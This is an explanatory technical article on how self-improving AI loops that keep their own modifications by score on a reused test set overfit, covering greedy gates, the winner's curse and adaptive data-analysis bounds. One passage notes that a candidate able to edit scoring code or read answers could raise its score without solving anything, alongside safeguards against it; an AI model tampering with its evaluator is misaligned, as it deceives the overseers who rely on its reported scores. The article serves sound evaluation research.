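# Overfitting to a reused test set when a system accepts or rejects its own modifications

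## Accept-or-reject testing of self-modifications

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself, such as its instructions, tools, program code or training procedure, to do its tasks better. Most such systems propose a change, run the changed version on a set of test tasks, and keep the change if the score goes up. They usually reuse the same tasks in every round, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, and so overfit to the test set. Along with changes that help, they keep changes that happen to suit those particular tasks or that scored well by luck, so the recorded score rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

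A researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whichever look significant will report many chance results, an error statisticians know well. A self-improving system can make the same error when it tests changes to itself, and it does so quickly, often with nobody reviewing its decisions. Shawn argues in *PACE* (2026) that developers have put nearly all their effort into generating better changes and decide which to keep by an unexamined rule of thumb. Some add a second validation split or occasional human inspection, but the automatic rule in each round is still to keep any change that raised the score.

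### The loop and the greedy gate

Some systems that accept or reject their own modifications rewrite a language model's instructions, some revise an agent's memory or tools, and some search over whole programs. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that all these systems share the same step. The incumbent, $c_t$, is the version in use at round $t$.

1. A proposer, usually a language model and often the same one that the system runs on, writes a modified version, the candidate $c'_t$.
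2. The system runs both versions on the validation set $D$, a fixed set of $n$ test items that stays the same from round to round. The measured score $\hat{s}_D(c)$ is the average mark that version $c$ gets on those items. For pass/fail items it is the fraction that $c$ solves.
3. A rule called the gate compares the scores and accepts or rejects the candidate.
4. After an acceptance the candidate becomes the new incumbent, $c_{t+1} = c'_t$. After a rejection the old one stays, $c_{t+1} = c_t$. Then the next round begins.

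The commonest gate is the greedy one:

$$\text{accept } c'_t \iff \hat{s}_D(c'_t) > \hat{s}_D(c_t).$$

The greedy gate accepts any increase in the measured score, however small. On a validation set of 25 pass/fail items, one more solved item is enough. If the proposer writes several candidates in a round, the gate takes the one with the highest measured score and accepts it if it beats the incumbent. If lower scores are better, the inequality is reversed.

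### Why systems test instead of proving

An older and stricter approach requires a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it finds a formal proof that rewriting now yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so a rewrite that passes is the best one available. However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, which for a system that learns from data means almost every improvement of interest. Uncertainty alone does not prevent a proof, since the axioms can include probabilities. Wu, Yin and colleagues explain in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that the difficulty is obtaining an adequate model of a complex learning system and then a proof about it. They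 propose replacing the proof with a statistical certificate that has a bounded chance of error.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof requirement with benchmark scores. Their example of an unprovable change is giving a coding agent an extra testing tool, which may help in one set-up and confuse the agent in another. Their system starts with one coding agent that edits its own code, while its underlying language model stays frozen. Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks it solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software repositories, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages.

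The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of a single incumbent, so it does not use the plain greedy gate. Every new agent that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, and its measured score affects how likely it is to become the parent of the next agent. Chance in the scores therefore affects which agents become parents. Later systems in the same line also judge changes by measured performance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, lists among them the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search follows a metric for a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the system edit the procedure that writes the modifications.

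### A worked case: autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, which is about as small as such a loop can be. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and the agent must not change it. The second contains instructions that a person writes in plain language. The third is the training script for a small language model, about 630 lines of code that include the model's design, the optimizer and the training procedure. The agent edits only this third file and may change anything in it.

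In each round, the agent edits the script and trains the small model for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor. It then measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better, and measuring per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it in the next round; otherwise, it reverts to the previous script. Karpathy expected about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

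The incumbent here is a training script, and the gate is the greedy gate with the inequality reversed. The agent adjusts the training code of a different, much smaller model, as Kahn notes in *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026), so strictly speaking it does not modify itself. The statistics of accepting and rejecting are the same either way.

Most edits fail. In the chart that Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. The kept edits include a deeper network, several changes to the learning rate, and a halved batch size, which fits more training steps into the five minutes. A run on a larger version of the set-up kept 29 of 276. Kahn reports a two-day run that kept 20 changes from 700 experiments. Those changes also cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

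Other developers soon copied the pattern. *TDAD*, a 2026 paper on a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking existing software, describes a loop that improves the tool itself and scores each version on 5 to 25 SWE-bench tasks. The loop accepted 4 changes in 15 iterations. Its gate is slightly looser than the greedy one because it also keeps changes that leave the share of solved tasks unchanged.

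*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, attributes the success of autoresearch to a "scalar and unambiguous" signal, because the validation loss either went down or it did not. Tan goes further, writing in the chart's caption that every kept change helped and that the agent was right to discard the rest. The chart shows that a measured number fell 15 times, which does not establish Tan's claim because such a number can fall without any change in the quantity it estimates.

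### True score, noise and false acceptance

The quantity that matters is the true score: the average score a version would get over all tasks of the intended kind and over all random runs. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, define it as an expected value. In the notation used above,

$$s(c) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim Q}\,[\,r(c, W)\,],$$

where $Q$ is the whole population of tasks, $W$ is one random draw from it together with any randomness in the run, and $r(c, W)$ is the mark, between 0 and 1, that version $c$ gets on that draw. Nobody can observe $s(c)$. The measured score $\hat{s}_D(c)$ estimates it, and two kinds of error separate them.

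Sampling noise comes from testing on a finite set of items. A validation set may by chance contain more tasks than usual of a sort that one version handles well. For pass/fail items its size is easy to work out. If the true score is $p$, the result on a single random item has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent items has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true score, is the square root of that:

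$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a system that solves 60% of all tasks is tested on 25 of them, the upper end of the range in *TDAD*, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 25} \approx 0.098$, or nearly 10 percentage points, so a score of about 50% or 70% would not be unusual. The standard error falls to 4.9 points with 100 tasks and to one point with about 2,400.

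Comparing two versions on the same items is usually more precise than this, because items that both versions solve or both fail don't contribute to the measured difference. According to Hu and Tang, $n$ items can resolve only differences on the order of $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ is the per-item variance of the difference between the two versions' results. In their experiments with rewritten instructions, $v$ ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. With 100 items, the smallest resolvable difference is therefore roughly 2 to 4.5 percentage points, which is still larger than many real improvements.

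When a loop tests every version on the same items, the sampling error from the choice of items is fixed for each version. Running a version on those items again will not average it away.

Execution noise is the variation between runs of the same version on the same items. It arises because language models commonly choose their words partly at random, and because a training run depends on its random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights, among other things. In the Hacker News discussion of Autoresearch started by the user simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last kept improvement on Karpathy's chart was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. The validation text is about 21 million tokens long, according to the online course page *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, so sampling noise is probably minor there, but execution noise matters if a change of seed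 alone can be accepted as an improvement.

Whether that edit was useful depends on whether the goal is to keep the trained model or the training procedure. Wu and colleagues distinguish a frozen model from a training procedure and require evidence that matches whichever one the system adopts. The model produced with seed 137 may well be slightly better, which helps someone who wants to use that particular model. But the edit does not improve the training procedure, because the average over all seeds is unchanged.

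The seed change was therefore a false acceptance for the training procedure, because the gate accepted a candidate whose true score was no higher than the incumbent's, $s(c'_t) \le s(c_t)$. This definition includes both neutral and harmful changes, and Shawn and Wu and colleagues both count the harmful ones separately. False acceptances can occur even if the proposer has no flaw. Suppose that a candidate and an incumbent have the same true score but solve somewhat different items. On a freshly drawn test set, the candidate is as likely to score higher than the incumbent as lower, so the greedy gate accepts it nearly half the time if ties are rare. A loop that has run out of real improvements will therefore keep accepting changes.

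The argument so far would hold even if every round used new test items. Reusing test items adds another problem if the reuse is adaptive, meaning that the choice of the next candidate depends on earlier scores on the same data. An ordinary statistical test assumes that the candidate was chosen independently of the test items. Sun and colleagues explain that adaptive reuse breaks this assumption, because later candidates depend partly on the validation set.

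Information about the test set can reach the proposer in several ways. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the proposer read four failed items from the validation set before each rewrite. The agent in *TDAD* receives the full history of earlier experiments. Even a proposer that learns only which candidates passed will build on those and drop the others. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reasonably argues that failed cases and summaries of common errors reveal different things about the data, and so may bias later scores by different amounts.

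The resulting gap between measured and true score is adaptive overfitting. Hu and Tang found that when greedy loops reused a validation set of 16 items, the loops' final measured score exceeded their accuracy on other items by 13 to 20 points.

### Three other reasons a score can mislead

A high score may be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with reuse, and the remedies differ.

One is contamination, where the test items or their solutions were in the underlying language model's training data. Zhang and colleagues consider this likely for SWE-bench and less likely for Polyglot. Contamination raises the score from the first evaluation, before the loop starts, whereas adaptive overfitting accumulates as the loop runs. A second sample from the same public benchmark will expose adaptive overfitting but may miss contamination, because the model may have trained on those items too. Detecting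 contamination requires items written after the model was trained.

A candidate that can edit the scoring code or read the answers can raise its score without solving anything. To prevent such tampering, *TDAD* makes its evaluation script read-only and checks the script's hash for alterations, while Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of past tests where no candidate can access them. These measures are necessary, but they do not prevent adaptive overfitting, which can occur even when every candidate is scored correctly, because the test set is finite.

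An accept-or-reject test can also measure the wrong thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible when both are coding tasks. In their later work on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption generally fails in other domains, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would not thereby get better at editing its own code. Autoresearch has a milder version of the problem, which Karpathy acknowledges, because its loop looks for the best model that one particular machine can train in five minutes. An unlimited supply of test items would eliminate adaptive overfitting but would not fix this problem, because even a perfectly accurate score would still measure performance on the wrong task.

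## How choosing by a noisy score inflates measured gains

A gate that keeps the highest-scoring candidate favours candidates whose measurement errors happen to be positive. The size of this effect is easiest to calculate when no candidate is better than the incumbent, because every measured gain is then an error. Suppose the incumbent answers yes/no questions and a proposer writes 100 candidates, all with the same true score as the incumbent, 50%. If the validation set has 400 items, the standard error of each measured score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400} = 0.025$, or 2.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the errors are independent, as they would be if every version answered each question by tossing a coin.

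### The best of 100 equal candidates

The score of one candidate, picked in advance, is too high about as often as it is too low. The highest of 100 scores is almost always too high. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of $K$ equal candidates overstates its true score by an average of

$$\kappa_K \times \text{SE},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This number is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The best of the 100 candidates will therefore score about $2.51 \times 2.5 \approx 6.3$ points too high, so a system that is right half the time appears to be right 56.3% of the time.

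The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 8.1 points at 1,000 candidates. For large $K$, $\kappa_K$ is close to $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, but Hu and Tang point out that this approximation is poor for the small numbers of candidates many loops use, giving 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four candidates. Adding items helps more reliably, since four times as many items halve both the standard error and the overstatement.

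Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate, which on average turns out to be worth less than estimated. The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of unknown value, the company that overestimates the value most tends to win and pay too much. Smith and Winkler cite an early paper on such bidding, *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), by Capen, Clapp and Campbell.

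Choosing by a noisy score still finds better candidates if there are any. Hu and Tang's model of the winner's curse splits the winner's lead over the average candidate of its round into a real part and a lucky part. If the true scores of the candidates have standard deviation $\sigma$, the real part is on average the fraction

$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

of the measured lead. Suppose that the 100 candidates differ in true score with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same as the standard error. The best of them will lead the average by about 8.9 points, and half of that lead will be real. The choice was a good one, but the score exaggerates how good. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper confirms the general pattern: the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart. In Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten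 instructions, candidates were often too alike for a small test set to separate them. With 16 items, the real part was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task.

The bias remains even if the system proposes only one candidate per round, because the gate also selects by the noisy score. Hu and Tang give the example of a candidate that is worse than the incumbent by exactly one standard error of the measured difference. It passes the greedy gate only 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so the system logs a small improvement when performance actually fell.

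### Multiple comparisons

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The more comparisons one makes, the more likely one of them is to look impressive by chance. Suppose the gate's threshold is set so that an equally good candidate would pass only 5% of the time. In the example this is 54.1%, or 1.64 standard errors above the true score. Of 100 such candidates, about five will pass, and the probability that at least one does is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction restores the intended 5% by dividing it among the comparisons. Each candidate then has a 0.05% chance of passing by luck, which requires a threshold of 58.2%.

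*Overfitting Explained* (1997) describes the mistake as comparing a score with the wrong reference distribution. The analyst takes the highest of several scores and asks how likely a single score would be to reach that level by chance. *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traces three known faults of machine-learning programs to this one error: choosing the wrong input variables, overfitting the data, and getting worse results from searching more widely.

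### Stored and re-run incumbent scores

A loop compares candidates one at a time with an incumbent, and the number of false acceptances depends on how the system scores the incumbent. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes two options. Under single evaluation, the system scores each version once and uses that score in all later comparisons. Under re-evaluation, it scores the incumbent again for each comparison.

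With a stored score, an equal candidate must beat the highest score so far, since the incumbent is whichever version holds that record. Counting false acceptances therefore amounts to counting records. After candidate $t$ there are $t + 1$ scores, including the original incumbent's. All of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and candidate $t$ sets a record with probability $1/(t+1)$. The first candidate passes with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3 and the hundredth with probability 1/101. The expected total is

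$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{101} = H_{101} - 1 \approx 4.2,$$

where $H_m = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$ is the $m$-th harmonic number. (Ties lower the figure slightly.) The loop thus accepts about four candidates although none is better, and its log shows a rising staircase that ends about 6.3 points too high. The harmonic numbers grow like the logarithm of $m$, so further false acceptances become rare.

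If the errors are execution noise, which changes on every run, re-running the incumbent removes its lucky score. Each round then compares two fresh scores with the same average, so the candidate wins about half the time, whether in round 1 or round 100.

| Equal candidates tried | Best one overstated by | False acceptances, stored score | False acceptances, re-run incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 points | 2.0 | about 5 |
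| 100 | 6.3 points | 4.2 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 points | 6.5 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 points | 8.8 | about 5,000 |

Shawn ran agents that chose their words partly at random, in a setting where no real gain was available. The greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. That is more than chance would produce in 10,000 rounds if the scores were independent random draws, each compared with a stored score.

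Accepting candidates that are equal to the incumbent wastes effort but does no direct harm. If the typical candidate is slightly worse, however, the system deteriorates. Suppose that each candidate is one point worse than the incumbent. The difference between two fresh, independent scores has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the candidate still outscores the incumbent 39% of the time, and the system loses about 8 points over 20 rounds. Hu and Tang prove the general version for a loop that draws new test items in every round. If every proposal lowers the true score by the same amount, the expected loss per round is that amount times the probability of acceptance, while every accepted change is logged as a gain.

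Re-running the incumbent does not remove the luck that comes from sampling noise. Most real systems have run-to-run noise as well, so a re-run removes only part of the incumbent's luck.

### How a stored lucky score blocks improvements

An inflated stored score makes the loop reject real improvements as well as false ones. After 100 rounds, the incumbent in the example has a stored score of about 56.3% and a true score of 50%. Suppose the proposer then finds a candidate with a true score of 53%. Against an accurate stored score of 50%, it would pass about 88% of the time. Against 56.3%, its measured score must exceed its true score by more than 3.3 points, which happens about 10% of the time. The loop appears to have reached a plateau, and someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that the proposer can no longer find improvements.

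Hu and Tang call this mechanism lock-in and looked for it in runs where they scored every candidate on 600 additional items. In the first round, 61% of candidates beat the incumbent's stored score on the reused validation set. In rounds 11 to 20, only 1.7% did. The share that did better on the additional items fell much less, from 50% to 16%. This suggests that the gate was rejecting real improvements, though many may not have been real, because most of the late ones were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the additional measurement. The share that improved by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that beat the stored score. Hu and Tang also tried drawing a new validation set in every round, in one setting with three random seeds, and the final gain did not rise. Lock-in follows from the arithmetic, but these results leave the size of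 its practical effect uncertain.

There is also a theoretical reason not to re-run the incumbent by default. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied a simple search program that keeps one string of bits, changes it at random and accepts the result if it scores at least as well. On a standard test problem, the version that stored its scores coped with a constant rate of noise, while the version that re-ran them slowed down drastically unless the noise was extremely rare. A re-run can make a good incumbent look bad, and a worse candidate can then replace it. A lucky stored score does little lasting harm in their problem, because random changes soon produce a string whose true score is that high. Such improvements may be harder to find for a mature agent. In the coin-tossing example, a candidate's true score would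 have to be more than 6 points above the incumbent's to match the stored score.

### Correlated errors

Real candidates are less independent than coin-tossers. An agent with one edited instruction will usually solve most of the items that its predecessor solved and fail most of those it failed, so only a few items affect the comparison. If two versions with the same true score get different results on a fraction $q$ of the items, the standard error of the measured difference is

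$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

If two systems answer 400 items by coin toss, they differ on half of them, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{0.5/400}$, or 3.5 points. If the candidate differs from the incumbent on only 10% of the items, the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.1/400}$, or about 1.6 points.

The winner's curse also shrinks. All candidates in a round are compared with the same incumbent, so if the incumbent scores low by chance, all their measured gains rise by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error specific to each candidate affects the choice. In Hu and Tang's runs, this part made up 44% to 60% of the variance. If it makes up half, its standard deviation in the example is $\sqrt{0.05/400}$, or 1.1 points, and the best of 100 equal candidates looks about 2.8 points better than it is,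 compared with 6.3 points when errors are independent.

But a candidate that resembles the incumbent also inherits much of its luck. Return to the coin-tossing system, and let each version keep a fixed list of answers to the 400 items. Each new candidate copies the incumbent's list and tosses new coins for a random fifth of the items, which changes the result on about a tenth of all 400. It keeps four-fifths of the incumbent's luck on average, so when the incumbent's score is 6.3 points too high, its successors' scores average 5 points too high. About one successor in five scores higher than the incumbent, compared with about one in a hundred independent candidates. Over 100 rounds, the gate makes about a dozen false acceptances and the measured score climbs to roughly 62%, although the system is still right half the time on any other set of questions. The proposer never sees a score or a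 failed item in this example. The gate's decisions alone are enough to inflate the score, because each candidate starts from answers that the gate has already selected.

These calculations offer a rough check on a real log. In the chart from Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the agent kept 15 of 83 edits. If none of the edits had any real effect and each run's luck were independent, comparing new scores with a stored score would keep about four. Any edit to a training script affects the whole training run, so each run probably gets mostly new luck from the random seed. If so, four is the right comparison, and most of the 15 edits were probably real improvements. The same count would be much weaker evidence of improvement in a loop that rewrites instructions and reuses a few dozen test items, because luck carried over from one version to the next can lead the loop to accept a dozen edits without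 any progress.

### Combining random guesses

Reusing a test set causes more overfitting when the proposer sees the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that it is easy to correct for many tests if the analyst fixes all the candidates before looking at the data, but not if the analyst chooses them in response to earlier results. They illustrate this with Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome and then fits a regression to them on the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even if all the variables are noise.

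Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large this inflation can get in a machine-learning competition. The organiser has $n$ hidden yes/no labels, and a contestant may submit lists of guesses and see each list's score. The contestant knows nothing about the problem and proceeds as follows.

1. Write $k$ lists of random answers and submit them.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the items right.
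3. For each item, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the result.

The final list scores far above chance on the hidden labels, and a short calculation explains why. The number of correct answers in a random list has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$. Among lists that come out above the mean, the average excess is about 0.8 standard deviations, or $0.4\sqrt{n}$ items. The contestant does not know which items these are, but the excess must lie somewhere among the $n$. For any given item, a kept list is therefore right with probability

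$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 400 items this is 52%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The vote adds up many such small advantages. About $k/2$ lists survive step 2. On each item, the right votes exceed the wrong ones by an average of $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ per list, which comes to $0.4\,k/\sqrt{n}$ in all. The random variation in this margin is about $\sqrt{k/2}$, or $0.71\sqrt{k}$. The margin grows in proportion to $k$ and its random variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, so their ratio is about $0.56\sqrt{k/n}$. As long as $k$ is well below $n$, the probability that the majority is right on a given item is then approximately

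$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.22\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With 400 items and 100 random lists, each with a true score of 50%, the vote scores about 61% and the best single list scores 56.3%. With 1,000 such lists, the vote scores about 81% and the best single list scores 58.1%. The error from picking the best list grows like $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ because it uses only the luckiest of the $k$ draws. The vote's error grows faster, like $\sqrt{k/n}$, because it combines the luck in every list that passed. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote achieves an advantage of this order with probability 2/3.

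Only the last of these submissions is adaptive. The random lists could all have been written in advance, and looking at their scores once is enough to build the last one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a simpler case in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst has $n$ samples of $d$ measurements, all pure noise, notes whether each measurement averages above or below zero, and combines the measurements with the matching signs. The combination appears to have a mean of $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$, although its true mean is zero. With 100 measurements and 400 samples, the apparent mean is 0.4 of a standard deviation.

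Blum and Hardt also simulated the random-guess method with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score became strongly biased as the number of submissions grew, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Only coarse rounding of the scores prevents this, because the method needs scores accurate only to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, a company that runs such competitions, rounded to five decimal places.

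A language model that improves an agent can accidentally exploit the test set much as the contestant did by combining lists. For example, it might try 20 small edits and merge the ones that raised the score slightly into a single candidate. The merged candidate will be better than the incumbent if some of the edits really help, but its measured gain will also include the luck of all the edits that passed.

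How much luck a proposer can combine depends on how many scores it sees. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. This works against random guesses because each success raises the score that the next one must beat. Only about $\log k$ of the $k$ lists get through, which limits the bias from the vote to the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. This argument assumes that the guesses are independent. In the copying example, each candidate started from the incumbent's answers, and the measured score rose to 62% even though the greedy gate also revealed only new records.

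## How many decisions a test set can support

A fixed test set can accurately score a very large number of candidates if no candidate is chosen using earlier scores. Under adaptive reuse, where earlier scores do influence the choice, the number guaranteed to be scored accurately is far smaller. A developer can't use either number to work out how much of a typical measured gain is real, because that depends on how large the true improvements are relative to the noise.

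### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose a developer writes $k$ candidates before seeing any scores, and wants every measured score to lie within $\alpha$ of the true score. For a single candidate and $n$ independent items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{s}_D(c) - s(c)| \ge \alpha\big) \le 2e^{-2n\alpha^2}.$$

The union bound extends this to many candidates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are correlated. The probability that at least one of the $k$ scores is off by $\alpha$ or more is therefore at most $2k\,e^{-2n\alpha^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

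$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 items, 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, $2k/\delta$ is 40,000, its logarithm is 10.6, and $\alpha = \sqrt{10.6/2000} = 0.073$. With 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are therefore within 7.3 points of their true values. This margin grows slowly with $k$, which appears only inside the logarithm. It would be 4.3 points for one candidate and 9.4 for a million. The bound is not very loose. If 1,000 equal candidates answer 1,000 items by coin toss, the best of them will score about 5.1 points above its true accuracy on average.

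To size a test set, turn the formula round:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

Measuring 1,000 candidates to within 5 points takes about 2,100 test items, to within 2 points takes 13,000, and to within 1 point takes 53,000. Tightening the margin of error increases the number of items needed far more than adding candidates does.

A gate compares two scores, so if each can be off by 7.3 points, the difference between them can be off by 14.6. Testing both versions on the same items makes this possible error much smaller. For the same 1,000 items and 1,000 candidates, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, bounds the error at about 5 points if each candidate is about as good as the incumbent and its result differs from the incumbent's on a tenth of the items.

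### What adaptive reuse costs

In a self-improvement loop, earlier scores influence later candidates, so the argument above no longer applies. Theorists study this using statistical queries. A statistical query is a rule that gives every possible item a mark between 0 and 1, and its correct answer is the average mark over the whole population. Scoring a candidate is one such query. An analyst asks $k$ queries, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and the problem is to find how many test items are needed to keep every answer within $\alpha$ of its correct value, whatever queries the analyst chooses.

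Plain reuse, which reports the exact average on the test set, does badly by this standard because the test set must grow in proportion to the number of queries, $k$. In the majority vote among random lists, the final score was too high by about $0.22\sqrt{k/n}$, so keeping that error below $\alpha$ takes about $0.05\,k/\alpha^2$ items. Dwork and colleagues note that this linear growth is inherent in reporting exact averages. Using fresh items for every query also takes a number of items proportional to $k$, roughly 2.1 million for 1,000 queries with an allowed error of 5 points.

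A loop that works in batches can use fewer test items. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls a sequence of queries $r$-round adaptive if it divides into $r$ batches and no query depends on answers within its own batch. A loop that writes 50 candidates in each of 20 rounds makes 1,000 queries, but it is only 20-round adaptive. It can test all the candidates in a round on one fresh test set, which takes about 42,000 items in total for a tolerance of 5 points. Dwork and colleagues give a method with the same rate that works even when the boundaries between rounds are unknown.

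Adding random noise to every reported score lowers the required test set size to about $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$, because the noise limits how much the answers reveal about any single item. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, improved this to $\sqrt{k}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$, with a computer-checked proof in Lean. Their method keeps several blocks of data, compares the answers from neighbouring blocks and adjusts the weights of the items when the answers differ. The rate nearly matches a known lower bound, so no method can do much better unless the set of possible items is small. The second term is at least as large as the first when $k$ is at most $1/\alpha^2$, so 400 adaptive queries at an accuracy of 5 points need about as much data as one query, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

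| Way of answering $k$ queries within $\alpha$ | Items needed, up to constant and logarithmic factors | Growth when $k$ rises from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One set, queries fixed in advance | $\log k/\alpha^2$ | less than double |
| One set, exact scores, worst-case adaptive queries | $k/\alpha^2$ | 100-fold |
| Fresh items for every query | $k/\alpha^2$ | at least 100-fold |
| Fresh items for each of $r$ rounds | $r \log k/\alpha^2$ | less than double if $r$ stays the same |
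| One set, classic added noise | $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ | 10-fold |
| One set, method of Gribelyuk and colleagues | $\sqrt{k}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ | at most 10-fold |

Those constants matter for test sets of ordinary size. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) tightened the guarantees for added noise, but adding noise still beat using fresh data for every query only when the dataset and the number of queries were both large. To keep all scores within 10 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence, the paper's formula for normally distributed noise breaks even at about 70 queries, where either approach needs roughly 28,000 items. Scoring 70 candidates fixed in advance would take only 400. Looseness in the bound explains little of this difference, since a hostile sequence of queries on 5,000 items produced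 errors within a factor of 2.5 of the bound, even at 50,000 queries. The noise method needs so much data because its guarantee has to hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit.

### The limit of about n² queries

If the number of test items needed to answer $k$ adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy grows as $\sqrt{k}$, then $n$ items are enough for on the order of $n^2$ queries. Other methods cannot handle many more without extra assumptions. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on slightly more than $n^3$ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to the order of $n^2$.

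Both results assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. The results also require far more possible items than the test set could cover, a condition that almost any set of tasks written in ordinary language meets. Steinke and Ullman prove a second version that needs no cryptographic assumption and holds for algorithms with unlimited computing power, but it requires each item's description to be about $n^2$ bits long.

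The proofs construct an analyst who defeats every efficient way of answering:

1. The analyst knows the whole population of items, but not which $n$ of them are in the test set.
2. The analyst asks queries whose marks form patterns across the items, like the invisible watermarks that let a film company trace a pirated copy to its buyer. Encryption hides each mark unless the corresponding item is in the test set.
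3. Accurate answers inevitably carry traces of the patterns on the test items, and the analyst uses these traces to identify the items.
4. Once nearly all of them are known, the analyst asks a query on which the test items get very different marks from the rest of the population.

Hardt and Ullman's analyst uses about $n^2$ queries on each item, or about $n^3$ in all. Steinke and Ullman's version identifies nearly the whole test set within about $n^2$ queries in total.

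A language model that tries to improve an agent differs from this analyst because it doesn't know the true population and has no reason to ask encrypted queries. Dwork and colleagues likewise describe the hardness results as concerning an adversary who knows the true distribution. The theorems therefore don't imply that a set of 1,000 items fails after a million ordinary evaluations. They don't guarantee that the first million are safe either, because the limit of $n^2$ applies to the best possible way of answering. A loop that reports exact scores can overfit badly after a number of queries proportional to $n$, as the vote among random lists does without any knowledge of the population. Many loops are also more exposed than the theorems assume because they show failed test items to the proposer, which gives it some of the information that the analyst needs many queries to extract.

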